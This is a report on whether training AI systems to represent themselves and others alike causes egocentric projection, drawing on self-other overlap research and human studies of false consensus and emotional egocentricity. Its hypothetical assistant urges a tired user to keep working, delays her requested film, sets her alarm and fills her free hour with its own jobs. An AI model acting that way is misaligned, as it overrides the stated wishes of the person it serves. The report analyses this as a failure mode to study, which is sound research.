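# Egocentric projection in AI systems that represent themselves and others alike

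## What merging self and other means, and the two errors it might cause

Egocentric projection means using one's own preferences, beliefs or feelings as an estimate of someone else's. For example, a host who likes strong coffee might assume that every guest does too and serve it strong. Psychologists have long studied this habit, mainly through the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice.

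Projection has become a question about AI because some researchers want to make AI systems safer by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways. They hope such a system will treat people well, but it might also mistake its own goals for a person's, or look after the person by a standard that the person does not share. Experiments can partly settle which of these happen, but "representing others as oneself" can mean several things with quite different consequences, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

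### Representations, reward and value

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or a neural network encodes something, such as a person or a goal. A language model, the kind of neural network behind present-day chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next word. A sentence about a tired woman and a sentence about a hungry man produce different lists. Researchers can measure how far apart two lists are, for instance by averaging the squared differences between matching entries. The later layers have only these numbers to work with, so when two situations produce nearly the same numbers, the network will tend to respond to them in nearly the same way.

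*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) uses the term self-other overlap for how similar a model's representations are when it reasons about itself and about someone else in a similar situation. Merging here means any process or training that increases this overlap. It can be partial, and Carauleanu and colleagues do not propose making it complete, because they accept that many tasks need a model to keep some distinctions between itself and others.

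Reward and value are terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, as a score for the result. Training then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a learner of this kind, stresses in *Social drives 1* (2025) that reward is a signal, not a thing in the world. Eating cheese will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain, but the cheese itself is not a reward.

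A value function is the agent's learned prediction of how much reward a situation will bring. In the usual notation

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what may happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for each finished task and nothing otherwise. A report that lacks only its last page may then have a value of 0.9, and a closed laptop a value near 0. The assistant has never met this particular report before. It extrapolates from the report's likeness to earlier ones, and the hope about merging starts from extrapolation of just this sort.

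### Why likeness might produce concern

Beren Millidge (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay he calls speculative. An agent's rewards are few and simple, but its world model is very rich. It cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts reward in new ones. Its world model also has to be compact. Keeping unrelated concepts for "pain when I have it" and "pain when others have it" would take at least twice the storage and twice the data, so an efficient learner uses much of the same representation for both. A reward model that extrapolates smoothly will then assign some of the badness of the agent's own pain to someone else's pain. As a result, an agent whose rewards were entirely selfish ends up caring a little about others, though this is strictly speaking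 a mistake by its reward model.

Millidge thinks the same thing could happen in an advanced AI with a learned reward model, to the extent that it encodes human states the way it encodes its own. Training on human text should make the two encodings more similar, while running in a data centre without a body should make them less so.

Carauleanu and colleagues cite neuroscience studies in which "extraordinary altruists", people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, show more self-other overlap than other people in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. They also cite studies in which people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. They propose raising overlap directly through self-other overlap (SOO) fine-tuning, which is further training that penalises differences between a model's activations on prompts about itself and on matched prompts about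 another. The brain studies are correlational. They also concern pain and distress, which both parties nearly always want to stop, so someone who assumes that a person in pain wants what they themselves would want will usually be right. The studies therefore cannot show what overlap does when the two parties want different things.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes rejects Millidge's argument. He points out that tofu and feta look alike and are both eaten with a fork, yet no adult likes feta because they like tofu. He argues that a learner that predicts the world well has to tell the two foods apart, and so learns a separate value for each from experience. The same goes for "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". Only the first fills my stomach, so any value that carries over to the second soon disappears unless some special mechanism protects it. On his account,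 the two thoughts will still overlap in meaning, because both use whatever encodes tofu.

If Byrnes is right, ordinary learning will not produce lasting concern for others, and a designer who wants it has to maintain it deliberately. But his objection gives much less reason to expect projection to fade. A system needs only overlap in meaning to use its own preferences as an estimate of someone else's, and he grants that this kind of overlap is stable.

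### Four things that could merge

As an example, suppose an assistant was rewarded in training for finishing tasks, and its user has been working on a report since the morning. It is now ten in the evening, the report is two-thirds done, and she wants to stop and rest. The assistant "believes" that she wants something if it predicts her behaviour, and plans its own, as though that were her aim. It "wants" an outcome if its training has left it favouring actions that lead to that outcome. Neither word is meant as a claim about the assistant's inner life.

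At least four things about the self and the other could merge. This four-part division is original to this report.

- **Knowledge**, or what each party takes to be true. The assistant has read an email that moves the deadline from tomorrow to Monday. If it treats what it knows as what she knows, it will not think of telling her.
- **Wants**, or what each party is trying to bring about. The assistant favours a finished report, and encodes her as favouring one too.
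- **Weight**, or how much each party's welfare counts when the assistant chooses what to do.
- **Recipient**, or who gets the benefit. She asks for a free hour tomorrow morning, and the assistant clears the hour and fills it with its own queue of jobs.

The hope described above needs only the weight to merge. A little notation makes this plain. Let the assistant score each possible action a by

score(a) = w_A · G_A(a) + w_U · G_U(a),

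where G_A is how good the result is by the assistant's own lights, G_U is how good it takes the result to be for the user, and the two w's are the weights. An indifferent assistant has w_U = 0. Treating her welfare like its own means setting w_U equal to w_A, and nothing in that equation fixes what goes into G_U.

Suppose finishing the report is worth 1 to the assistant and 0 to the exhausted user, and rest is worth 0 to the assistant and 2 to her. An indifferent assistant scores finishing at 1 and rest at 0, so it pushes on. With equal weights of 1 and an accurate G_U, finishing scores 1 and rest scores 2, so the assistant lets her go to bed. If the assistant also merges the wants, using its own values in place of hers, finishing scores 2 and rest scores 0. It now gives her as much weight as itself, but it makes the same choice as the indifferent assistant, by twice the margin. More concern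 for her would widen that margin.

Even an assistant that understands what is good for her may not do what is best for her if it gives its own good equal weight. If a finished report were worth 3 to the assistant, its own preference would outweigh her rest, even though it understood what she wants. People who hire an assistant may not want its goals to count at all.

The proposed mechanisms may change what an agent thinks others want, as well as how much weight it gives their interests. In Millidge's account, an agent comes to care about another person because a valuation it learned for itself spreads to a neighbouring representation, bringing the agent's own likes and dislikes with it. This is harmless for pain, but for finished reports it produces the doubled push described earlier, in which the agent counts its own preference again as the user's. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest, as future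 work, that developers increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, while taking care not to damage tasks that need the two kept distinct. They hope the model would then reason about its goals and human values in a more integrated way. It might, if training moved the model's goals towards the user's. But a penalty on the difference between the two representations would also shrink if the model's picture of the user's goals moved towards its own, which nobody wants.

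Some designs assume from the start that other agents' wants resemble the learning agent's own. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues describe empathy as letting us assume that others are like us and have goals analogous to our own. Their method, EMOTE (2024), infers another agent's rewards by reference to the learning agent's own value function. In their example, an agent drawn to green balls meets an agent drawn to red ones. Analogous goals can have different objects, but the first agent must still have something that corresponds to what the second one wants, and an assistant that never tires may have nothing that corresponds to rest.

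Research on people gives a reason to expect problems from merging self and other. Kirsch, Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *Mothers are more egocentric towards their own child's bodily feelings*, report a consensus among researchers that overlap between self and other helps one person understand another only when their experiences are aligned. Otherwise, people need self-other distinction, the ability to keep their own states separate from those they attribute to someone else. When this ability fails, a person's own state can affect their judgment of the other person, which is egocentric bias, or the other person's state can affect their judgment of themselves, which is altercentric bias. An AI assistant with altercentric bias might work more slowly for every user because one of them is tired.

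### An error of belief and an error of value

In goal misattribution, the AI believes that a human wants what the AI wants. In the example, the assistant believes that the user wants to finish the report, and it tries to help her do so. When she writes that she has had enough for today, it takes this as discouragement, replies that she is nearly there, and offers an outline of the last third.

In distorted care the AI acts for a human's interests but serves the wrong beneficiary, the wrong standard of good, or the wrong trade-off. This time the assistant knows that she wants to rest, and would say so if asked. It still keeps the document open, puts off the film she asked for until another section is done, and sets her alarm for six. It wants her to have a good evening, but it applies the wrong standard, because its training taught it that a good evening is one in which things get finished.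 The beneficiary would be wrong if it kept working to clear its own queue and counted that as a favour to her. The trade-off would be wrong if it counted her rest as good for her but gave it too little weight against finishing a page.

Goal misattribution is an error of belief and distorted care is an error of value, so correcting one need not correct the other. Better information corrects goal misattribution, because an assistant that cares about the user will help her stop once it learns that she wants to. The same information doesn't correct distorted care, because the assistant already has it, and a more accurate model of the user may even help the assistant steer her. Changing the assistant's values, in turn, need not correct its beliefs. If designers gave it the single aim of serving whatever the user wants, but it still estimated her wants from its own, it would help her finish the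 report when she wants to stop.

In more extreme cases, too, an agent can understand a mind without caring about it. Millidge's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans ideally to maximise its reward. It could simulate a person's mental state perfectly and feel nothing about that person's distress. Distorted care is less extreme. It combines accurate knowledge with real but misdirected concern, and Byrnes finds it in ordinary sympathy. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that the wish to see others feel better gives people some motive to slip an unhappy friend an antidepressant against the friend's wishes, though other motives usually win. The same essay describes people who want others to be in situations they themselves would enjoy, especially when they are not paying much attention to the other person. That pattern could come from either error or both.

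Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether the error is goal misattribution or distorted care. Kirsch and colleagues describe a parent who feels cold and suggests another layer to a child who is warm enough. The parent may have misjudged how the child feels, or may know that the child is warm now and be thinking of the night ahead, which Kirsch and colleagues regard as regulation and not necessarily a failure of empathy. The same two explanations could apply to an assistant that urges a tired user to carry on working. The assistant could also be right, because her report is due at nine and she has forgotten. A tester can start by asking the assistant what the user wants, and then watch what it does. A wrong answer suggests goal misattribution. If the assistant answers correctly but then acts wrongly, that suggests distorted care, provided the tester can say what the right action would have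 been. To say that, the tester has to decide whether the user's wish tonight or her judgment next week should take priority.

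## How people judge others by themselves, and when that is a mistake

Goal misattribution closely resembles the false consensus effect in humans, which is easy to produce in a laboratory. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of the effect is a mistake. A person's own choice is evidence about other people, and sometimes the only evidence available. Projection does harm when a judge gives that evidence too much weight, and the right weight depends on how similar the judge is to the person being judged.

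### Four stories and a sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who then reveals that a crew has filmed the remark and asks permission to use it in a commercial. The others concerned a vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three, a $20 speeding fine that the driver could pay or contest, and a referendum on the space programme. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then gave their own choice.

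Ross and colleagues also studied students who faced a real choice instead of only reading about one. Eighty students arrived for a study of "communication techniques", and the experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Anyone who refused would still get course credit. Another 104 students read about the same request and said what they would do.

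| Choice | Share who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release for the commercial | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write the term paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote for a cutback in the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| Wear the sandwich board (imagined request) | 52% | 61.4% | 30.4% |
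| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

In every row, the people who made the choice gave higher estimates of how common it was than the people who did not. With the real sandwich board, those who agreed and those who refused each believed they were in the majority. The gap was widest for the "Repent" sign. Exactly half the students agreed to wear it, and they guessed that 63.5% of others would too, while those who refused guessed 23.3%.

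The second row shows why the definition of the effect has to be comparative. Four in five students wanted to write alone, but those students estimated that only 67.4% shared their preference. Their estimate was too low, yet still higher than the one given by students who preferred to work in groups. Ross and colleagues claimed only that people think their own choice is more common than those who choose differently think it is. This is weaker than the usual description of the false consensus effect, that people overestimate how many others agree with them. Their example is a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows that few people would join him, but he thinks the act is less odd than other people do.

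Their evidence on plain preferences is weaker than their evidence on choices. In a separate questionnaire, 80 students placed themselves on 34 items and estimated how other students would answer. On 32 of the items, students thought their own answer was more common than students who answered differently did, as predicted, but many of the differences were small. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. For basketball against football, there was a very small difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. Averaged over the five preference items, students with a given preference estimated that 45.6% of students shared it, while those without it estimated 39.8%. So people do project their tastes, but the sandwich-board result is a poor guide to how strongly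 they project any particular taste.

Ross and colleagues also asked what sort of person would make each choice. Students who had refused to wear the real sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who wore it than about someone who refused, but students who had agreed to wear it did not. People tend to treat a choice like their own as a normal response to the situation, and a different choice as a sign of an unusual personality. An assistant with the same habit could believe a user who says she wants to stop work but still think that people in general want their reports finished, and so repeat the error with the next user.

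Ross and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the effect: people mostly meet others who resemble them, their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative, and they fill in the missing details of a situation in their own way. A student who pictures friends jeering at the sign will refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse too. The student may understand how other people feel about ridicule and misjudge only how much of it there will be. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports the third explanation: the effect tended to be larger on questions that left more room for personal interpretation. When a user writes that she has "had enough", an assistant might likewise misread her by assuming the wrong situation, such as that the current chapter bores her.

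The basic finding has held up well. *False Consensus Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 23 studies and 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. It also describes more recent work in which lobbyists and journalists thought the public shared their views.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

These results show what people guess, but not how they arrive at the guess. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people start from their own view and move away from it in small steps. They check the new estimate after each step and stop at the first one that could plausibly be the other person's view.

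Suppose a host likes his coffee at strength 9 on a scale of 10 and wants to guess what a guest would like. He starts at 9, remembers that most people like it weaker, and tries 8. That still seems too strong, so he tries 7. If he considers anything from 4 to 7 plausible for a guest, he stops at 7, although the middle of that range is 5.5. He has adjusted for the difference between them, but his guess is still too close to his own preference.

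If this account is right, people should be more egocentric when something cuts the process short and less egocentric when something keeps them going. Epley and colleagues tested the first prediction on 96 students, using short stories about a man called Tom. In one story, Tom sees a comedian on a friend's recommendation and either loves the show or finds the comedian arrogant and tedious. He then leaves a flat-toned voicemail telling another friend, Steve, to go and see how hilarious the comedian is. The students know whether Tom means it, but Steve does not. They had to say whether Steve would hear the message as sarcastic.

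Students who took their time expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 50% of the messages that followed a bad experience and 45% of those that followed a good one, so their private knowledge made almost no difference. For students who had only three seconds to answer, the figures were 66% and 28%, a gap of 38 points rather than 5. The hurried students were also slower when they decided that the listener would hear the message differently from how they heard it themselves (1,013 milliseconds on average, against 820), as one would expect if disagreement takes extra steps.

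To test whether a reward makes people's guesses about others more accurate, Epley and colleagues gave 61 students two cups of cola, told them which was Coke and which was Pepsi, and asked what percentage of people who hadn't been told could tell them apart. Students offered no reward guessed 64.8% on average, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer guessed 54.4%. In an earlier test, half of the uninformed tasters had answered correctly, no better than chance. The reward cut the average overestimate from about 15 percentage points to about 4.

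A simpler explanation would also fit both results: people average their own view with what they know about the other person, and hurried or careless judges give that knowledge too little weight. Another experiment provides evidence against this explanation. Some students estimated how many of 100 readers would take an email from Tom as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. After a good experience, the plausible range was 64% to 78% and the average estimate was 78%. After a bad one, the range was 59% to 73% and the average estimate was 61%. Averaging should produce estimates near the middle of each range, but these were at or near the end closest to the student's own reading of the email. Under time pressure, the estimates moved further in the same directions, to 83% after a good experience and 44% after a bad one, while the ranges hardly changed.

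The evidence from a fourth experiment is less clear. Students nodded or shook their heads while they made an estimate, on the theory that nodding makes people more willing to accept whatever they are considering. The overall pattern fitted the prediction, but neither of the two comparisons behind it was statistically significant on its own.

All these experiments tested how people judge what others would hear, taste or understand, not what others want. Van Boven, one of the four researchers, later worked with other co-authors on a similar account of how people judge one another's emotions, in which people first estimate how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. Judging emotions is closer to judging wants, and it seems reasonable to expect the same process for both. But preferences vary more from person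 to person than the taste of cola does, and people who know this may be willing to adjust further.

The account also suggests a risk in merging representations of self and other. Epley's participants could adjust because they knew that they had heard the story behind the message and Steve had not. Time and money helped them use that knowledge. An AI system that encodes its user's wants in nearly the same way as its own may have no such difference to work from, and in that case more time to think would not help it. Researchers have to test present language models to find out whether they show a false consensus effect at all.

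### When one's own choice is good evidence

Ross and colleagues called the effect a bias because if the two groups of students give different estimates, at least one group must be wrong. But people can be wrong without reasoning badly. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) describe a 1989 paper in which Robyn Dawes reexamined the 1977 data and argued that the students were right to think their own choices were common.

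His argument is easiest to follow for a judge who knows nothing at all about other people. Let p be the share of people who would agree to wear the sign. With a uniform prior, the judge starts out treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The judge then considers the request and agrees to it. If the judge is a typical member of the population, the chance of that happening was p. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, therefore gives each possible value of p a new weight in proportion to p itself. The best estimate is the average of p under those weights:

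∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Someone who agrees should estimate that two-thirds of other people would agree, and by the same reasoning someone who refuses should estimate one-third. The students who faced the real sandwich board gave 62.2% and 33.0%. That is close to what a perfect statistician with no other information would have said.

But the students had other information, because they lived among the people they were judging. After n observations, of which k are agreements, the same reasoning gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a student has already seen ten others face the request, and five agreed. Adding the student's own agreement gives 7/13, or about 54%, and adding a refusal gives 6/13, or about 46%. The justified gap shrinks from 33 points to 8. Dawes's argument shows that some gap is reasonable, but its size depends on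 what the judge already knows, which the 1977 experiments did not measure.

Projection can also help people rank things by popularity, a point that Krueger and Clement credit to a 1987 paper by Hoch. By definition, most people are in the majority most of the time. In Krueger and Clement's example, 70% of people like each of two film actors, and 30% like each of two others. If people's tastes for the four are independent, 65% of people have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and 8% have tastes that correlate negatively with it. A person who cannot tell which of their own tastes are unusual therefore does best to assume that others share each one.

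Krueger and Clement found the same thing in practice when they showed 122 students 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and asked whether they agreed and what percentage of adults would. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than those who disagreed. The students' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures. This fell to about 0.01 once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, so projection accounted for practically all the accuracy the students had.

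The students also projected more than they should have. Krueger and Clement checked whether each student overestimated agreement more on the statements that the student endorsed than on the rest. A student who projected by the right amount would show no correlation between endorsing a statement and overestimating agreement with it, but the average correlation was 0.16. Explaining the bias to students beforehand and asking them to avoid it did not reduce it. Showing them the correct figure after each estimate cut their average error from about 22 points to about 19 but left the bias in place.

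The chance of a prize removed most of the cola drinkers' error, while direct warnings did nothing here. This is probably because the cola drinkers knew exactly what set them apart from the people they were judging, so they could correct for it by trying harder. A student who likes poetry, and who hears only that people tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, still doesn't know how many adults like poetry.

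Krueger and Clement then tested the statistical defence more directly. If people use their own choice as a sample of one, they should give a randomly chosen stranger's choice equal weight. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", estimated how many people would agree with it, and then saw the answer of one other student, apparently picked at random from a database. In their final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points, and the stranger's answer made a difference of 9.5. When the two answers conflicted, students who agreed with the statement estimated 58.9% agreement, and students who disagreed estimated 47.2%. With equal weighting, the two answers should have roughly cancelled out, and with a uniform prior both estimates should have been 50%.

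The students also expected the stranger to project about as much as they did themselves. Knowing about the habit in someone else did not lead them to correct for it in their own case. They may have had some excuse, since each student was certain of her own answer but could doubt one that a computer had supposedly fetched. That doubt would have been justified, because the experimenters had invented the stranger.

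A third experiment weakens that defence. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to suppose that they had met one participant who agreed, then three, then twenty. At the start, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would not. After imagining twenty participants who had all agreed, the two groups gave estimates of 66.7% and 51.8%, still 15 points apart. Krueger and Clement calculate that, with that many observations, one choice more or less should move the estimate by less than 5 points.

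For comparison, another 97 students estimated the percentage of blue chips in an urn after drawing chips from it. One blue chip should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%, as one's own choice does in Dawes's argument, but three-quarters of the students left it at 50%. Since most people ignored a single chip, they are unlikely to be reasoning carefully about statistics when they rely heavily on their own single choice. Krueger and Clement conclude that projection comes from a simpler egocentric habit, which looks rational when the judge has no other information. I find their explanation of the habit convincing, but it doesn't undermine Dawes's main point that some reliance on oneself improves a guess, whatever the reason for it.

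### How much weight the self deserves

A simple model shows how much reliance is right. The derivation and the numbers in this part are the report's own arithmetic. Let X be how strongly the judge wants something, and Y how strongly the other person wants it. Measure both so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 for exactly opposed preferences to 1 for identical ones. The judge's guess is wX, that is, w times the judge's own preference. This w is a weight on evidence, and has nothing to do with the weights on each party's welfare, w_A and w_U, in the earlier example. The expected squared error of the guess is

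E[(Y − wX)²] = E[Y²] + w²E[X²] − 2wE[XY] = 1 + w² − 2wρ.

The derivative of the error with respect to w is 2w − 2ρ, so the error is smallest at w = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². A judge who ignores their own preference (w = 0) guesses the average for everyone and has an error of 1. Projection with a positive w beats that only if w² − 2wρ is negative, which means w must be less than 2ρ.

When two people are fairly alike, with ρ = 0.6, full projection (w = 1) gives an error of 0.8, compared with 1 for ignoring one's own preference and 0.64 for the best weight, 0.6. When two parties have little in common, with ρ = 0.1, full projection gives an error of 1.8, nearly twice that of ignoring one's own preference, and even the best weight only reduces the error to 0.99. Full projection is worse than ignoring one's own preference when ρ is below 0.5, and if the two parties' preferences are opposed, any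 projection makes the guess worse.

A sensible judge would project more when they are typical of the people they are judging, and less when they are not. Krueger and Clement's students did not do this. How strongly a student projected had almost no relation to how well that student's answers matched the public's (the correlation was 0.003). People do seem to make a cruder adjustment, based on whether they belong to the group they are judging. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier study in which students projected too much onto people in general and onto their own sex, but not onto groups they did not belong to.

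Merging might weaken that safeguard in an AI. Training that makes a system encode people more as it encodes itself could raise w, the system's reliance on its own preferences, without changing ρ, its actual likeness to people. With ρ at 0.1, raising w from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the error from 0.99 to 1.15. If the training also made the system's preferences more like people's, ρ would rise too and the same w might do no harm, so developers would have to measure both w and ρ.

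A single question isn't enough to measure ρ for an AI, because an assistant brings the same preference to every user. If it favours finishing reports with strength c, and users' wishes average 0, projecting adds wc to every guess and makes the expected error 1 + w²c², which is always worse than guessing the average. A tester has to compare the assistant's preferences with people's across many questions, much as Krueger and Clement did with their 40 statements, to find out whether the assistant's preferences carry any information. The answer could differ a great deal between topics. A model trained on human writing might have much the same taste in films as its users but quite a different attitude to stopping work at ten in the evening, and a single average would hide this.

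The right weight also falls as other evidence comes in. Suppose ρ is 0.6, and the user has sent a message whose content has a correlation of r with what she really wants. Suppose too that the message and the assistant's own preference are related only because both are related to her wish. The best weight on the assistant's own preference is then

w = ρ(1 − r²) ÷ (1 − ρ²r²).

With no message it is 0.6, as before. With a fairly informative message (r = 0.7) it drops to 0.37, and with a very clear one (r = 0.9) to 0.16. Krueger and Clement's students largely failed to make this adjustment when twenty strangers gave the same answer. An assistant that projects a little before its user has spoken may be making good use of scarce evidence, but projection is much harder to justify after she has told it she wants to go to bed.

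### What behaviour leaves open

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, so an AI cannot leave out its own preferences and learn other people's just by watching what they do. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

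Suppose the user works on her report until midnight three nights running. She may want the report finished and be pursuing that aim sensibly. She may want to sleep and be bad at stopping. She could even be someone who always does the opposite of what would satisfy her, or she could want nothing and act purely from habit. If the observer is free to assume any way of turning wants into actions, each of these explanations can fit everything she does and everything she would do in any other situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help the observer choose between them.

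Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Given a description of her behaviour, "She does what she does, and wants nothing" is a very short theory. To choose between the explanations, the observer needs assumptions, which observing her behaviour cannot supply, about which actions reflect what she wants and which are mistakes. One such assumption is that what she plans in the morning is a better guide to what she wants than what she does when she is exhausted.

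People nevertheless infer what others want constantly, and often agree about it. One explanation is that they take the missing assumptions from their own minds. Van Boven's account of emotional judgment suggests how, since it holds that people judge others by first judging how they would react themselves. Someone who has stayed up too late against their better judgment will recognise the same lapse in a friend, and will not conclude that the friend hates sleep. If this is right, people cannot avoid some projection, and it works because they tend to go wrong in similar ways. This argument rests on a psychological theory and is not part of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

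The proof also gives less support to projection by an AI than it might appear to, because it requires an observer to assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions, but not that people want what the observer wants. A person can use their own experience of temptation to understand a friend's lapse while knowing that different things tempt the friend. An AI may not have suitable experience to draw on. If it never tires, its own way of failing at tasks is a bad model of why someone stops typing at ten at night. It could instead base its assumptions on what people have written about tiredness, regret and self-control, or on what its user tells it about which of her habits she would like to be rid of. Those assumptions might be wrong, and her behaviour alone could not confirm them, but they would not come from the AI's own preferences.

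## How closeness weakens the line between self and other

According to simulation theory, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman did much to develop, people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation, letting their own emotions and decision-making respond, and attributing the result to that person. People who do this need some way to avoid attributing everything in their own minds to the other person, and the theory explains how they manage this and how they fail.

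*How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?* (Weigand, Trilla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people about to cross a rope bridge, one thrilled and the other terrified of heights. To predict how her companion feels, the thrilled one has to imagine being afraid of heights and let her own mind react to that. She also has to keep her excitement out of what she imagines, which Goldman calls quarantine. If some of it slips in, she'll expect her companion to enjoy the crossing more than he will. Quarantine is compatible with anchoring and adjustment, since a person can let some of her own state in and then correct for it too little.

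Running the simulation on one's own mind can also cause an error that quarantine can't prevent. Someone who has never feared heights may fail to imagine another person's dread even if she completely shuts out her own excitement. An assistant that never tires could misjudge a user's tiredness in the same way. Experiments on people mostly test failures of quarantine, because the participants have similar bodies and emotions.

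### Feeling one thing and judging another

To detect whether people's own feelings affect how they judge someone else's, researchers need two people who feel different things at the same moment. In *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias*, Silani, Lamm and colleagues (2013) did this using touch. Pairs of strangers each felt a pleasant or unpleasant material that they couldn't see, while pictures showed what was supposedly touching them and their partner. When the two touches differed, people's ratings of their partner's feelings shifted towards their own.

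The size of the effect varied between the two behavioural experiments in *Affective states influence emotion perception* (Trilla, Weigand and Dziobek, 2020), with partial eta squared values of 0.074 and 0.277. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects in the analysis are set aside, so the share was about 7% in one experiment and 28% in the other.

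Silani and colleagues also used brain imaging, which linked the right supramarginal gyrus to overcoming egocentric bias. This region lies just in front of the right temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people separate what they know from what others know. When the researchers disrupted the supramarginal gyrus with magnetic pulses, egocentric bias increased. This suggests that people need the region to overcome the bias, whereas imaging alone can show only that the region is active while they do so. Simulation theory would predict this result if the region helps with quarantine.

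Weigand and colleagues tried the opposite, using a weak electric current meant to make the region more active. They randomly assigned 47 adults to 20 minutes of real or sham stimulation, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who received which. The participants imagined situations that some people enjoy and others fear, such as a skydive, and rated their own emotion from −100 (very fearful) to 100 (very happy). They also rated other people's faces, both without context and after being told that the person was in one of those situations. If someone who would love to skydive rated a face at 60 without context and at 80 after being told that the person was skydiving, that counted as 20 points of egocentric bias.

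The sham group showed an average bias of 5.1 points, and real stimulation made no overall difference. When a face and the participant's own emotion conflicted, the current seemed to reduce the bias for fearful faces (from 6.8 to 2.8) and increase it for happy ones (from 3.3 to 7.2), but neither change was statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the magnetic-stimulation result, but it doesn't refute it either, because it used a different task and had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

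The current did unexpectedly improve performance on a test of visual perspective-taking, to 91% correct from 82% in the sham group. The researchers suspect that it spread to the neighbouring temporoparietal junction. In a later study by Riva and colleagues, summarised in the University of Vienna's *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging*, older adults were more egocentric than younger ones. The supramarginal gyrus's connections with areas that process touch partly explained the difference, but its level of activity did not. The region probably matters, but researchers can't yet treat it as a simple switch between self and other.

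The evidence that people's own feelings affect their judgments of others is stronger than the evidence about the brain region. Trilla and colleagues had 50 adults recall happy, neutral and sad events and watch matching clips, then decide whether faces that mixed happiness and sadness looked happy or sad. The same people were more likely to judge a face happy when they felt happy than when they felt sad. Because the researchers induced these moods, the effect is causal, at least for ambiguous faces.

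### Mothers and their own children

The experiments described so far involved strangers. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether the effect grows when two people are close, and replaced the pictures with a direct view of the other person's arm. Two people sat side by side with a curtain between them, and each put a forearm into a box that hid their own arm but let them see their partner's. An experimenter stroked both forearms at the same time, with pleasant materials such as a cotton ball or unpleasant ones such as a scourer. Participants learned only afterwards whether to rate the touch for themselves or for the other person.

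Suppose a woman feels cotton while she watches a scourer touch her partner's arm. If she rates the scourer as more pleasant for her partner than when they both feel one, her own sensation has influenced her judgment. Kirsch and colleagues averaged this shift with the corresponding shift for pleasant touch to get an egocentric bias. They calculated altercentric bias in the same way, from people's ratings of their own touch. The table gives both as Cohen's d, the average bias divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

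| Participants | Egocentric bias (d) | Altercentric bias (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 adult strangers at a public event | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 30 adult strangers in a laboratory | 0.47 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| 68 mothers, all pairings together | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The 68 mothers had come to public events with their children. Thirty-five sat beside their own child, and 33 beside a child they didn't know. Mothers beside their own child showed an average egocentric bias of 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the others. The difference is a little under two-thirds of the standard deviation across all the mothers, and is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The children were egocentric too, but their bias didn't clearly depend on whether the woman was their own mother.

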